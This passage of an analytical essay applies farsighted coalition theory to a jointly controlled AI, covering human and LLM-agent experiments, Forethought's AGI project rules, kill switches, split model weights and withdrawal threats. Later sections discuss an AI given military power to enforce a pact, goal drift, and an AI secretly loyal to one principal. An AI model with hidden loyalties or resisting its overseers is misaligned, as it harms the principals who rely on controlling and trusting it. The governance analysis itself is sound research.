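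Automated negotiation seems most likely to produce the case in which $\delta$ is close to 1, any party can cancel an agreement, and the signatories divide the surplus period by period. Heitzig can't prove that the grand coalition must form under these conditions, and he has no counterexample, so the question is still open.

It could help if signatories instead shared the long-term gain from an agreement, including its effect on later negotiations. Under this division, if every agreement is worth having for its signatories as a group in the long term, nobody ever cancels one, and $n$ parties reach the grand coalition in at most $n-1$ steps at any discount factor $\delta$. However, the payments needed to divide long-term gains this way can become very large as $\delta$ approaches 1.

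### What happens without unlimited payments

Heitzig assumes throughout that the parties can make payments of any size. Without such payments, the grand coalition may produce the most in total but leave somebody worse off. Suppose that two principals get 5 each from separate AIs, and that a shared AI would be worth 10 to the first and 4 to the second. A payment of 3 would give both of them 7. If the first can't pay the second, the second has no reason to sign, and they keep their separate AIs. The parties can therefore fail to reach the grand coalition without any cycle, by settling for less than full cooperation.

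The persistence results still hold because their proofs don't use payments. The arrival result for small quarrels also holds if the payoffs still meet its condition. Limits on payments might help in some cases, since the deals that block the grand coalition may need large payments too. In the four-party cycle, A and B each get 120 by forming a pair, which may require one to pay the other. Heitzig leaves open which effect is stronger.

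For a shared AI, this assumption may matter more than the possibility of a cycle. If no payment can make up for lost influence, a principal who would lose influence by joining will probably stay out, however quickly the others negotiate.

### Climate agreements

A country benefits when others cut their emissions, whether or not it has joined them in an agreement. The usual test of a climate agreement is whether any member would gain by leaving, or any outsider by joining, if no other country reacted. Early models predicted that typically only two or three countries would take part, according to the literature review in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026).

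Herings, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch (2010), in *Coalition Formation among Farsighted Agents*, describe a public-good model that can illustrate this. Each member of a coalition of $s$ countries gets

$$Q - \tfrac{1}{2}s^2,$$

where $Q$ is the total amount of the public good and $s^2/2$ is the member's cost of helping to provide it. Each coalition provides an amount equal to the square of its size, and a country on its own counts as a coalition of one. If there is only one larger coalition, a member gains $(s-1)(s-3)/2$ by leaving it. This is positive whenever $s$ is more than three, regardless of how many countries there are.

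With four countries, the payoffs are as follows:

| Coalition sizes | Each member of a larger coalition | Each country on its own |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | – |
| 3, 1 | 5.5 | 9.5 |
| 2, 2 | 6 | – |
| 2, 1, 1 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | – | 3.5 |

A myopic country leaves the full agreement because it expects to get 9.5 instead of 8. A farsighted country also considers what the other three might do with only 5.5 each. One of them could leave, followed by another, until all four countries are alone and get 3.5 each. They would then all gain by restoring the full agreement. If each step takes one period, the first of the three to leave gets 5.5, then 3.5, then 8 in every later period. That is better than staying at 5.5 forever if $\delta$ is above 4/9.

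Herings and colleagues prove that a chain of this kind always leads to the grand coalition in the class of games that Mauleon and Vannetelbosch studied earlier, where outsiders benefit from others' cooperation. The grand coalition is therefore a farsighted stable set by itself, although the usual myopic tests don't select it in this model.

With four countries, similar chains also lead to any arrangement in which three countries cooperate and the fourth stays out. Each of these arrangements forms a stable set by itself, as full cooperation does, so foresight is also compatible with a permanent free rider.

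The threat of collapse is also weak because, once the fourth country has left, all four would do better to restore the full agreement immediately than to go through a collapse first. If the fourth country expects the others to do so, it can leave, collect 9.5 for one period and then go back to 8. The threat works only if the other three won't take it back so quickly.

Whether this reasoning applies to a shared AI depends on whether outsiders gain from the members' cooperation. They might gain if the project made AI safer for everyone, and principals would then be tempted to leave the burden to others. If the shared AI instead gave its members an advantage over outsiders, principals would lose by staying out, and free riding would be much less of a problem.

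Grabisch and colleagues model how far ahead each country looks. Countries join or leave an agreement one at a time, with probabilities proportional to their immediate gains. A myopic country considers only these gains. A farsighted country, which looks $\tau$ steps ahead, takes part in a sequence of moves only if the total value credited to it over those steps is at least what it could secure alone. Whenever the country joins or leaves, its credit rises or falls by the same amount as the coalition's worth.

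Suppose country 1 starts an agreement, countries 2 and 3 join in turn, and country 1 then leaves. Let one country be worth 1, any two together 3, and all three 6. Country 1 has a credit of 1 for the first three steps, but its departure reduces the coalition's worth from 6 to 3, so its credit falls to −2. It will take part if it looks three steps ahead, but not if it looks four steps ahead and foresees its own departure. Countries 2 and 3 can still form their agreement without it, so foresight changes how the final agreement forms but doesn't make it larger.

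A penalty for leaving, such as damage to a country's reputation, can make a larger agreement stable in this model. In the four-country public-good example, a penalty above 1.5 would keep even a myopic country in the full agreement.

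## How far ahead do people and AI agents actually look?

Most theories in the earlier sections assume that a player considers either a single move or any number of moves. Real principals are probably somewhere in between, and Grabisch and colleagues let each country look a set number of steps ahead. In the exclusion example, A refuses to help B exclude C because B would exclude A next. That threat is only two moves away, but it doesn't deter a principal who looks one move ahead.

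### A limited horizon

Herings, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch, in *Stability of networks under horizon-K farsightedness*, replace the two extremes with a number $K$, the most moves that a player can follow. Their theory is about networks in which two players can form a link if both agree, and either can cut it alone. An improving path is the network version of indirect dominance: everyone who makes a change prefers the final network to the one they change. A set of networks is a *horizon-K farsighted set* if it meets three conditions:

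1. Any change that leads out of the set could end, within $K$ moves including the change itself, at a network where someone who made it is no better off than before.
2. From every network outside the set, a series of improving paths, each at most $K$ moves long, leads into it.
3. No smaller set inside it meets the first two conditions.

Under the first condition, a bad ending exactly $K$ moves away deters the players even if it wouldn't last, because they can't see any further. A bad ending fewer than $K$ moves away deters them only if it is in the set.

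We can apply the first condition to the exclusion example by considering coalitions instead of links. If $K=1$, A sees that joining B raises its influence from 0.25 to 0.43, so it joins. If $K=2$, A also sees that its influence would then fall to zero, so it refuses. B refuses to join C for the same reason. To prevent exclusion, A and B must both look two moves ahead. If only A does, B will help C exclude A and then lose its own place. How far C looks doesn't matter, because C is the stronger member of both its pairs.

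The full definition excludes ABC whatever $K$ is. *Stability of networks under level-K farsightedness* (Herings, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch, 2014) showed, for an earlier version of the theory, that looking further ahead only removes networks from the set for $K=1$, apart from special cases. ABC isn't in that set, because A and B gain at once by excluding C, and B then gains by excluding A. The second condition counts these two exclusions as a series of one-move paths even when $K=2$, although an A who looked two moves ahead would never start it. The first condition alone describes A's decision better than the full definition does.

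Looking two moves ahead can also make a principal fear something that won't happen. In the earlier group, D, with power 10, shares control with A, B and C. Suppose A considers helping B and C exclude D. If A looks two moves ahead, it sees that B and C could exclude it next, so it refuses. If A looks three moves ahead, it sees that C could then exclude B, so B wouldn't help exclude A. The same reasoning reassures B and C.

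| Moves that everyone looks ahead | Powers 3, 4, 5 | Powers 3, 4, 5, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | one ruler in the end | one ruler in the end |
| 2 | all three stay | all four stay |
| 3 or more | all three stay | the other three exclude D |

D is therefore safest among principals with a moderate amount of foresight.

In some models, the foresight required grows with the size of the group. *Horizon-K Farsightedness in Criminal Networks* (Herings, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch) shows that a network linking all $n$ criminals is a horizon-K farsighted set by itself if they look at least $n-1$ moves ahead. In other models, the prediction for fully farsighted players doesn't hold when foresight is limited. When fully farsighted firms form research partnerships, the predicted outcome is two groups, with three quarters of the firms in the larger one. *Limited Farsightedness in R&D Network Formation* (Mauleon,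 Sempere-Monerris and Vannetelbosch, 2021) shows that this arrangement fails the first condition under limited foresight, whereas two groups of nearly equal size satisfy it for any $K$ of at least two.

### Four players and a costly first link

Kirchsteiger, Mantovani and colleagues (2016), in *Limited farsightedness in network formation*, tested how far ahead people look. The details are in a chapter of Mantovani's 2012 thesis, *Essays in Forward Looking Behavior in Strategic Interactions*. The experiment had 288 students in 72 groups of four, and each group played one of three games three times.

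The four players started with no links. At each stage a computer picked two of them at random. The pair could form a link if both agreed, or either could cut the link if they already had one. Play stopped when all four said they didn't want any more changes, or at a random point after the 25th stage. The players knew what they would earn from every possible network, and they were paid only for the final one.

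Each player got 20 if nobody had a link. The first link would cut the payoffs of the two players who formed it to 2 each, so myopic players would never form one. Farsighted players would accept that loss to reach a better network, which was different in each game.

| Game | Groups | Farsighted prediction | Payoffs there | Shortest farsighted route out | Share ending there | Share ending without links |
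|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | everyone linked | 40 each | none | about 70% | under 20% |
| 2 | 18 | three linked, one left out | 47 each, 20 for the outsider | three moves | about 70% | under 20% |
| 3 | 18 | a line of four | 48 at the ends, 26 in the middle | two moves | about 20% | about 50% |

The shares for the first two games are approximate figures from the last time the groups played. Around 90% of groups left the network without links at some point, so most people weren't purely myopic. In game 3, groups reached the line almost as often as groups in the other games reached their predicted networks, but most later left it.

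A player in the middle of the line had 26 and could hope for 48 by cutting a link and forming a new line with another player in the middle. Two thirds of the groups that left a line started this way. But once a player had cut a link, other changes became attractive, and many groups ended up with no links and 20 each. Mantovani concludes that the players foresaw the few moves needed to reach a better position but not the reactions that would have deterred a fully farsighted player.

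Unequal payoffs don't explain the difference, since game 2 had them too. The power of larger coalitions doesn't explain it either, because three players could together improve on the prediction in game 2, whereas no coalition could improve on the line in game 3. However, players in game 3 may also have found it harder to agree on where to stop, since there are twelve possible lines and only one network with every link. With only 18 groups in that game, the experiment is decent evidence for limited foresight but doesn't measure it precisely. The analysis of individual choices suggests that people looked about two moves ahead.

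*Myopic or Farsighted?*, an earlier paper by the same team (Kirchsteiger, Mantovani and colleagues, 2011), reached a stronger conclusion from the first game alone, classifying more than 70% of the subjects as farsighted and only 8% as myopic. But nobody in game 1 has a farsighted reason to leave the complete network, so players with a short horizon would stay there just like those with unlimited foresight, and it took the other games to distinguish the two.

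In all three experiments in Mantovani's thesis, most people looked between two and four moves ahead. In one, two players took turns to stop or continue for up to twelve rounds. Whoever stopped in round $r$ got $4r$ euros and the other player got $r$. A first player who reasoned backwards from the last round would stop immediately. On average, people stopped at about round 3.5 when they saw the payoffs in a diagram and at about round 4.1 when they had only the formula. Mantovani attributes this difference to later payoffs being harder to consider with only the formula. With practice, people stopped earlier in both versions. A charter that spelled out what each group could do after an exclusion might therefore help principals look further ahead.

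### Three players paid every second

In Kirchsteiger and colleagues' games, the predicted farsighted networks, once formed, were also stable when players were myopic. Teteryatnikova and Tremewan (2019), in *Myopic and farsighted stability in network formation games*, looked for networks that would be stable only if players were farsighted. Their 144 participants played in groups of three for 20 rounds of 30 seconds, with new partners each round. They could form or cut links at any time, and the current network determined their pay every second.

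In both of their games, three links paid 22 to each player, while a single link paid 30 to each of the linked pair and 6 to the outsider. Only the payoffs with two links differed:

- *Game I.* One of the linked pair could gain at once by adding a link to the outsider. The other two would then want to link up as well, leaving everyone with 22. Foresight therefore protects the pair. The network with three links needs no such protection, because cutting a link reduces the cutter's payoff to 17.
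- *Game II.* Anyone in the network with three links could gain at once by cutting one. The player who still had two links would then want to cut one of those. This might leave the first cutter in a pair with 30, or alone with 6. Nobody could gain at once by leaving the pair.

The complete network in Game II resembles ABC in the exclusion example, because someone who helps break it up may be excluded next. The table shows how often a network in place for one payment was still in place for the next.

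| Network | Game I | Game II |
|---|---|---|
| Three links | 92% | 79% |
| Two links | 45% | 52% |
| One link | 68% | 89% |

The networks that myopic players had no reason to change were the most stable in both games. Changing only the payoffs with two links reversed which of the other networks was more stable. But networks that needed foresight to be stable still lasted better than those that no sensible theory predicts would be stable, and some survived for a whole round.

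Which theory did best depends on how strict the test of stability is. If a stable network only has to be more likely to continue than not, two theories of cautious, farsighted players, both related to Chwe's largest consistent set, identified exactly the right networks in both games. The farsighted stable set missed the complete network in Game II because it allows the first player to cut a link to hope for a good outcome. Under a stricter test, the myopic theories did best.

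Caution was sensible in Game II. When a first cut from the complete network led to a second, the player who made the first cut ended up better off only 45% of the time. That player received 30 if better off and 6 if not, an average of 16.8, compared with 22 for staying. Between the first and last ten rounds, the chance that the complete network would last until the next payment rose from 74% to 82%, but this increase wasn't statistically significant. The corresponding chance for the pair in Game I showed a statistically significant rise, from 63% to 74%.

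### From cutting links to leaving a coalition

The third game in Kirchsteiger and colleagues' experiment is closest to the withdrawal example. A player in the middle of the line cuts a link, hoping to return on better terms, much as principal 1 suspends its supply of computing power. The result suggests that people can find such two-move manoeuvres but may underestimate what could follow.

The evidence on exclusion is less direct. In Teteryatnikova and Tremewan's experiment, a player whose partners cut it off could be back a few seconds later, and would have new partners in the next round. In the exclusion example, an excluded principal never returns. People might be more careful when a mistake is permanent, so the experiment could understate how well the fear of being excluded next protects a group. Unlike Kirchsteiger and colleagues' players, those in this experiment were also paid every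 second, which gave them a reason to take short-term gains.

Real principals would have months to think and could hire analysts, but they wouldn't be given a list of every payoff. The number of possibilities also grows quickly with the number of people. Morbitzer, Buskens and colleagues (2014) point out in *How Farsightedness Affects Network Formation* that five people can form 34 structurally different networks, and argue that limited foresight matters in small networks as well as large ones. The exclusion example has only six states, and its important threats are two moves away. Principals who look as far ahead as most of these students could probably see them, if they knew the rules and believed that the others would use them.

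### Language-model agents

AI agents might represent their principals in such negotiations. In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) studied agents based on GPT-4, Claude-3 and Llama-3, which are much weaker than the best models now available. Each agent had scores for skills such as mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. A coalition's value was based on its members' best score in each skill, minus a penalty that rose with the coalition's size, and members shared this value equally. The agents compared possible groups and stated which they preferred.

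Over 2,400 episodes, the researchers measured how often the agents reached a *Nash-stable* division into groups, meaning that no single agent would rather join another group or be alone. The rate depended heavily on the instructions:

| Method | Nash-stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 41.8% |
| Simple matching procedure that takes the best immediate option | 52.1% |
| Prompt to reason step by step | 58.4% |
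| Five-step procedure for comparing coalitions | 73.2% |

Better instructions clearly helped, but the test covers only one agent making one move, so an agent could pass it without considering how the others would respond. Many failures may also have occurred because the models had trouble telling similar options apart. To choose reliably, GPT-4 needed the options to differ in value by about 0.15 and Llama-3 by about 0.22, but some differed by only 0.08.

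The value formula may also make cooperation less attractive than it looks. In Guo and colleagues' worked example with three agents, each agent gets about 0.10 in a pair and about 0.02 when all three work together. By the same formula, each would get at least 0.30 alone. The only Nash-stable outcome there is therefore for nobody to cooperate, so a high stability rate needn't mean that agents are good at holding a coalition together.

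Guo and colleagues describe other recent work in which language models propose compromises between parties or detect coalitions in the board game Diplomacy. Those tasks don't measure whether an agent foresees a chain of defections either, and there seems to be no good test of this yet.

A direct test could put an agent in A's place and offer it the chance to exclude C with B's help. In one version, C would lose its vote, leaving B free to exclude A next. In the other, C would keep its vote, so B couldn't exclude A alone. A's immediate gain is the same in both. An agent that looks one move ahead should accept both offers, while one that looks two moves ahead should refuse the first. Changing the powers and the story between trials would make it harder for the agent to succeed by recognising a familiar puzzle.

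### If AI advisers see further than the principals

None of the experiments covers an AI system that can follow these chains better than the principals it advises, so the effects of such an advantage can only be inferred from the examples.

In the exclusion example, good advice to A and B would protect joint control, because each would learn why to refuse to join a stronger partner. In the withdrawal example, equally good advice could weaken joint control. A supplier who looks one move ahead sees only the immediate loss from a suspension, but an adviser could point out that the talks might end on better terms.

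Unequal access to advice would endanger the principals without it. If A has an adviser and B doesn't, C can persuade B to help exclude A and then exclude B. A should therefore want B to have good advice too, and might even pay for it, while C benefits if B doesn't get it.

An adviser would also need to judge how far ahead the other principals look. When A, B and C consider excluding D, an adviser that looks three moves ahead could tell A that B won't turn on A afterwards. But if B looks only one move ahead, B may join C against A. A would then have been safer with a less sophisticated adviser that told it to leave D alone.

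If all the principals consulted the same system for advice, its forecasts could give them the shared expectation that many farsighted theories assume. In the withdrawal example, a forecast of how the talks would end could determine whether principal 1 suspends supply, and so could help bring about the predicted outcome. The principals would then have reason to care who controlled the system, especially if it was the shared AI itself.

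## How do these results apply to proposals for a jointly controlled AI?

Several recent proposals set out who would control a shared AI and on what terms. One of the most detailed is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought. It describes a joint effort by several governments to build AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can do essentially any economically useful task more cheaply than people can. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to own a global network of communications satellites.

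This section takes its voting rules, treaty terms and estimates from Forethought and the other writers on AI agreements. None of these writers uses farsighted theories, so the conclusions about chains of defection come from applying the earlier sections to their work.

### The rules of the project

The project would have nine founding members. Five of them (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are important to making advanced chips. All members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project.

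| Subject | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Equity, which determines votes | US 52%; the other founders 15% between them; 10% for all countries in good standing; 23% for later investors |
| Ordinary decisions | more than half of the votes |
| Major decisions | two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founders |
| Data centres | half in the US and half in other founding countries, with kill switches available to all founders |
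| Model weights | encrypted and split among the founders, two thirds of whom must agree to decrypt them |

The *model weights* are the numbers that make up a trained AI, and anyone with these numbers and enough chips can run a copy. (They have nothing to do with the weights that represent each principal's influence.)

The US could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, including those on the AI's objectives, its deployment and amendments to the treaty, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of at least six of the nine founders. But the draft treaty attached to the proposal includes only the two-thirds requirement. Companies can invest but can't vote, so if they bought all the equity set aside for later investors, the US would have 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5% of the votes. Under the draft treaty, it could then make every major decision by itself.

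In the exclusion example, a principal with more than half of the power can exclude the rest without help. The other founders would therefore have to rely more on the count of founders, the split model weights and the kill switches than on their votes. The US would need five partners to decrypt the model, and the other eight founders could decrypt it without the US. This protection is weaker than it looks, because the model has to be decrypted in a data centre to run, and half of the data centres would be on US territory.

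Forethought includes the kill switches to guard against the US taking over those data centres. In a footnote, Forethought concedes that the US might not accept the switches. As an alternative, Forethought suggests that each founder own a fixed fraction of the chips and be able to destroy them if it thinks others are breaking the agreement.

### The terms of exit

The draft treaty has no withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country can't leave such a treaty unless all the parties consent, the parties intended to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw (quoted in Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). A narrow exception also covers fundamental changes that nobody foresaw. Finke thinks the exception might apply if a country outside an AI agreement had a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than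 the members.

Finke writes about agreements that limit the computing power used to train AI, not about a shared AI. He recommends a five-year term, with withdrawal allowed in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. He chose four months partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so a member would have time to respond to a rival outside the agreement. If no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, he would omit the withdrawal clause.

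Intelsat was more permissive. Under Article XVI of its agreement (published online by JAXA, Japan's space agency), a member could leave on three months' notice without giving a reason. A departing member lost its votes as soon as it gave notice, but still owed its share of earlier commitments. The other members could also expel a country that broke the agreement. United Nations treaty records show that the Republic of China (Taiwan) gave notice on 10 September 1976 and that its withdrawal took effect on 10 December.

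A member that gives notice immediately loses its votes, so giving notice just to get better terms is risky because the others can decide how to respond without it.

### What a leaver can take

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers two ways for members of a US-led partnership to use the model that the partnership trains. Users could connect to the model remotely, or a licensed organisation in each country could hold a copy of the model weights. A country that left the partnership would lose access to the model if its users had only connected remotely, but it might keep a working model if an organisation there held the weights.

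This difference could decide whether any division of the benefits is stable. In the earlier game, where three principals divide 12 and any pair can secure 6, the equal split is in the interior of the core and forms a farsighted stable set by itself. Suppose any pair could instead secure 9 by leaving with a copy. Each pair would then need at least 9 to stay, so the three pairs' payoffs would have to total at least 27. But each principal belongs to two pairs, so those payoffs total only twice 12, or 24. The core is therefore empty, and under Ray and Vohra's sovereignty conditions no division forms a farsighted stable set by itself.

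Splitting the model weights helps by limiting what a small group can take, but it doesn't stop staff from leaving with what they know. Among the threats other countries could make against a US-only project, Forethought lists banning their citizens from working on it.

A supplier can't force a new bargain by leaving if the remaining members can carry on without it. Under Forethought's plan, the eight other founders would have half the data centres and enough parts of the key to run the existing model without the US, but improving it would be harder. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that no middle power alone can match US or Chinese AI, although together they can preserve some independence. European countries have agreed to set up a joint laboratory with initial funding of over a billion euros, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier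 research lab*, but Forethought expects the largest single training run to cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade.

### Whether expelled members still count

Forethought's plan has no procedure for expelling a founder. If expulsion were a major decision, requiring two thirds of the votes, and only founders had votes, no group could expel others without the US. Suppose also that a smaller group would give each remaining member more influence. The number of founders expelled would then depend on how the rules count those already expelled.

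If the requirement is always two thirds of the *current* founders, seven of the nine can expel the other two. The seven are then safe with one another because expelling anyone else would leave five or six members, and four of those could expel the rest. If the requirement stays at six of the *original* nine, six founders can expel the other three. These six are safe because no five of them can act without the sixth.

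The split model weights work like the second rule. An expelled founder keeps its part of the key, so decrypting the model still takes six of the original nine parts unless the remaining members re-encrypt it and divide up a new key. A safeguard meant to protect all nine founders could therefore make six of them more willing to expel the other three. In practice, the founders aren't interchangeable, and expelling the Netherlands, for example, could cut off the project's supply of machines for making advanced chips.

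A unanimity rule avoids the problem but lets any member block a decision. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty to restrict AI development, would set up an executive council initially consisting of the US and China. Both countries would have to agree to any new action by the council.

### Whether others can see a defection

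Chwe's theory assumes that everyone sees each move, but a country might secretly run a copy of a model or train a forbidden one. In *Part III* of a report on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose AI chips with a built-in processor that could reveal or prevent such cheating. They also use a simple model to estimate how large a first defector's advantage would have to be before an agreement became unstable.

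Two powers have an agreement to limit AI development, which is worth 1 to each of them. If one cheats, the other abandons the agreement once it finds out, and they race to build more powerful AI. The race ends in catastrophe with probability $d$. Otherwise, the first defector wins with probability $p$, and winning is worth $W$. Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. Neither power has a reason to cheat if

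$$W(1-d)\,p < 1.$$

With $W = 1.5$ and $d = 0.1$, a defector would need more than a 74% chance of winning. Fast detection keeps that chance, $p$, closer to a half. But if winning is worth twice as much as the agreement ($W = 2$), a 56% chance is enough.

The defector in this model is already farsighted, since it judges cheating by the race that would follow. But Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a country would probably rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe. If losing were worth 0.3, the threshold of 74% would fall to about 68%. The model also has only two sides, so it leaves out the fear of being excluded next.

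Aarne and Petrie compare chips that prove how they have been used with chips that block forbidden tasks. They think an agreement based on proof of use would probably be more stable, because both sides could abandon it equally quickly. If the chips enforced the rules themselves, a country that had secretly learned to override them could race ahead while its rivals' chips were still restricted.

If defection takes a long time to detect, immediate gains matter more, which makes the core a better guide. *Towards mutually assured cooperation*, a short post in favour of a shared AI programme, warns that people may recognise the moment when AI becomes decisive only in hindsight. Conventions that depend on memory are also harder to enforce, because the principals can't punish the first defector without knowing who it was.

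### Whether a departure is final

Countries sometimes change their minds about leaving treaties. As Finke recounts, the US left the Paris Agreement, rejoined it and later gave notice again. North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then took the notice back before it came into effect. It announced its withdrawal again in 2003, but many other members don't recognise that withdrawal.

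The fear of exclusion that protects ABC depends on exclusion being permanent. If A could return later, helping B exclude C would be less dangerous. By contrast, the equal split can replace the division (3, 3, 6) only if principals who have separated can reunite. A charter that makes rejoining easy therefore weakens the fear of exclusion and makes it easier to renegotiate by walking out.

### When the AI enforces the division

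The exclusion example also assumes that B can't bind itself to keep A after the two exclude C. Suppose instead that any pair can have the AI enforce their division permanently, in the same step that excludes the third principal. AB, AC and BC then become final. ABC now fails every test in the earlier sections, even Chwe's, because A and B both gain by excluding C and no later move can take that gain away.

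A and B are the most likely pair, since each would get a smaller share with C. If the shares were negotiable, C could offer one of them a better deal, and any pair might form. The outcome would depend on which pair signed first.

If all three lock in their shares first, ABC is final instead, and no pair can change it. So the same technology can end joint control or make it permanent, depending on who uses it first.

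C would gladly sign the three-way pact, but A and B would refuse if they expected to make a pact with each other. They might agree to the three-way pact before anyone knows which pair will form. If each pair seemed equally likely, A could expect an average of 0.268 without the three-way pact, and B could expect 0.339. These are barely more than the 0.25 and 0.33 that the three-way pact guarantees, so even a slight dislike of risk would give them reason to sign.

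A pact between A and B also has to take effect by the time C is excluded, because once C is gone, B would rather exclude A than sign. But until then, C shares control of the AI that is supposed to enforce the pact. Under Forethought's plan, changing the AI's objectives would take at least six founders. One constraint that the draft treaty gives as an example would prevent the AI from being loyal to a single country or person, but it wouldn't stop six countries from making the AI loyal to them as a group.

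### Could an AI keep the commitment?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, suggest that AI could solve commitment problems of this kind. Parties with different values could jointly design AI systems that represent a compromise, then give those systems enough power, including military power, to enforce it. They call the idea speculative. The systems would need to have and keep the intended goals, and nobody else could be able to overpower them.

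Finnveden and colleagues expect that people could meet these conditions with enough time and investment. Human-level AI would suffice, and its designers could test it at length before relying on it. To keep its goals from drifting, they could regularly restore it to an earlier state, have several copies vote on decisions, or ask a fresh copy of the original to judge difficult cases. However, Finnveden and colleagues are less confident about this than about storing the text of an agreement without errors, because they can't rule out every source of drift.

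Their strongest claim is that an institution backed by most of the world's economic and military powers could stop others from building rival AI, so its own AI wouldn't need to be competitive. This claim fits a pact among all three principals better than a pact between two. If A and B made a pact, C, the most powerful of the three, would be outside it and have a strong motive to sabotage it.

A pact between two principals doesn't have to be completely reliable to destabilize ABC. Suppose the pact either holds permanently or fails at once, and that if it fails, the stronger member excludes the weaker. The weaker member then gains from joining if its share in the pair, multiplied by the chance that the pact holds, is more than its share in ABC.

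| Pair | Weaker member | Share in ABC | Share in the pair | Chance of holding needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | A | 0.25 | 0.43 | more than 58% |
| AC | A | 0.25 | 0.375 | more than 67% |
| BC | B | 0.33 | 0.44 | more than 75% |

The stronger member needs no reassurance, because it gets everything if the pact fails. The pact also doesn't have to last forever. If A discounts the future at 5% a year, it gains from joining B as long as the pact lasts at least about 17 and a half years.

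The weaker member would still have to trust that the AI wasn't secretly loyal to its partner. For security processors, Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs each make one and that the chip work only when the two processors' outputs match. Nobody has an equally simple check for an AI's goals. Aarne and Petrie also point out that a rule against future changes that disadvantage particular states would be hard to write precisely, and a three-way pact would need a very similar rule. Even a loyal AI couldn't enforce the pact if one principal could switch off its computers.

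A permanent division also conflicts with Forethought's aim of not locking in major decisions where possible. The draft treaty is an interim agreement that the members would replace within five years of achieving AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the same approach worked for satellites. The US started with about 60% of the votes, but the later agreement capped its share at 40%. Everyone had expected the US's technological lead to shrink. With AGI the lead might grow instead, and the other founders would then renegotiate from a weaker position.

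### Withdrawing compute as a threat

Forethought suggests that allies could persuade the US to join by threatening to withhold chips or the machines that make them. Once the project existed, a supplier could use the same threat to demand a larger share, as principal 1 does in the withdrawal example. The threat's success would depend on how long the others needed to replace the supply.

Suppose again that the payoffs are annual and that the AI will be useful for three more years. If principals 2 and 3 give in at once, they get 3 a year each, or 9 in total. If they instead build a replacement in $T$ years, suppose that they get 2 a year until it is ready and 4 a year afterwards, while principal 1 then gets nothing. Ignoring the cost of building it, each of them gets

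$$2T + 4(3-T) = 12 - 2T,$$

which is more than 9 if $T$ is less than a year and a half. Principal 1 should therefore suspend supply only if a replacement would take longer than that. If it had to keep supplying the project during four months' notice, the replacement would have to take more than 22 months to build.

Finke cites a plan to build a gigawatt-scale data centre in 12 months, so by this calculation a country that withheld one would probably fail. A smaller demand might still succeed. With a one-year delay, principals 2 and 3 would each accept losing up to two thirds of a unit a year to avoid a suspension, but not the full unit they would lose under $z$. This fits Forethought's view that threats against the US might not need much credibility if the other countries asked for little.

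Suppliers of chipmaking equipment have a stronger position. Forethought describes TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands as currently irreplaceable. But if they withheld their products, existing chips would keep running, so the damage would come slowly. Forethought adds that the US might no longer need these suppliers once it had enough chips. In the Intelsat negotiations, European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (Caffarra, 2026) argues that integrating European industry with US AI companies would leave Europe more dependent on them.

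The kill switches in Forethought's plan could give every founder a way to suspend the project. Suppose that any of three principals can halt the AI, leaving everyone with a payoff of 1, and that all three must agree on terms to restart it. There are three possible bargains, each giving one principal 4 and the others 3. A principal who gets 3 can halt the AI, hoping to restart it under the bargain that gives them 4. Each bargain is a farsighted stable set by itself, and all three are in the largest consistent set. The theory therefore doesn't favour any one principal, whereas it did when there was only one supplier.

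Letting founders destroy their chips instead gives them less bargaining power, because a founder can't offer to turn destroyed chips back on in return for better terms. But if the US had already taken over the project, the other founders would have little to lose by destroying theirs. The threat could therefore help deter a takeover, though it would be of little use in disputes over shares unless a founder could destroy a few chips at a time.

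Aarne and Petrie describe a similar danger in chips that enforce shared rules. If the rules expire regularly and all the major powers must sign each update, one of them could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. They suggest letting a single signature extend the current rules. In the withdrawal example, this would protect the old bargain because principal 1 could no longer get from $x$ to $y$ by refusing to sign. But a country could then publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones on its own chips.
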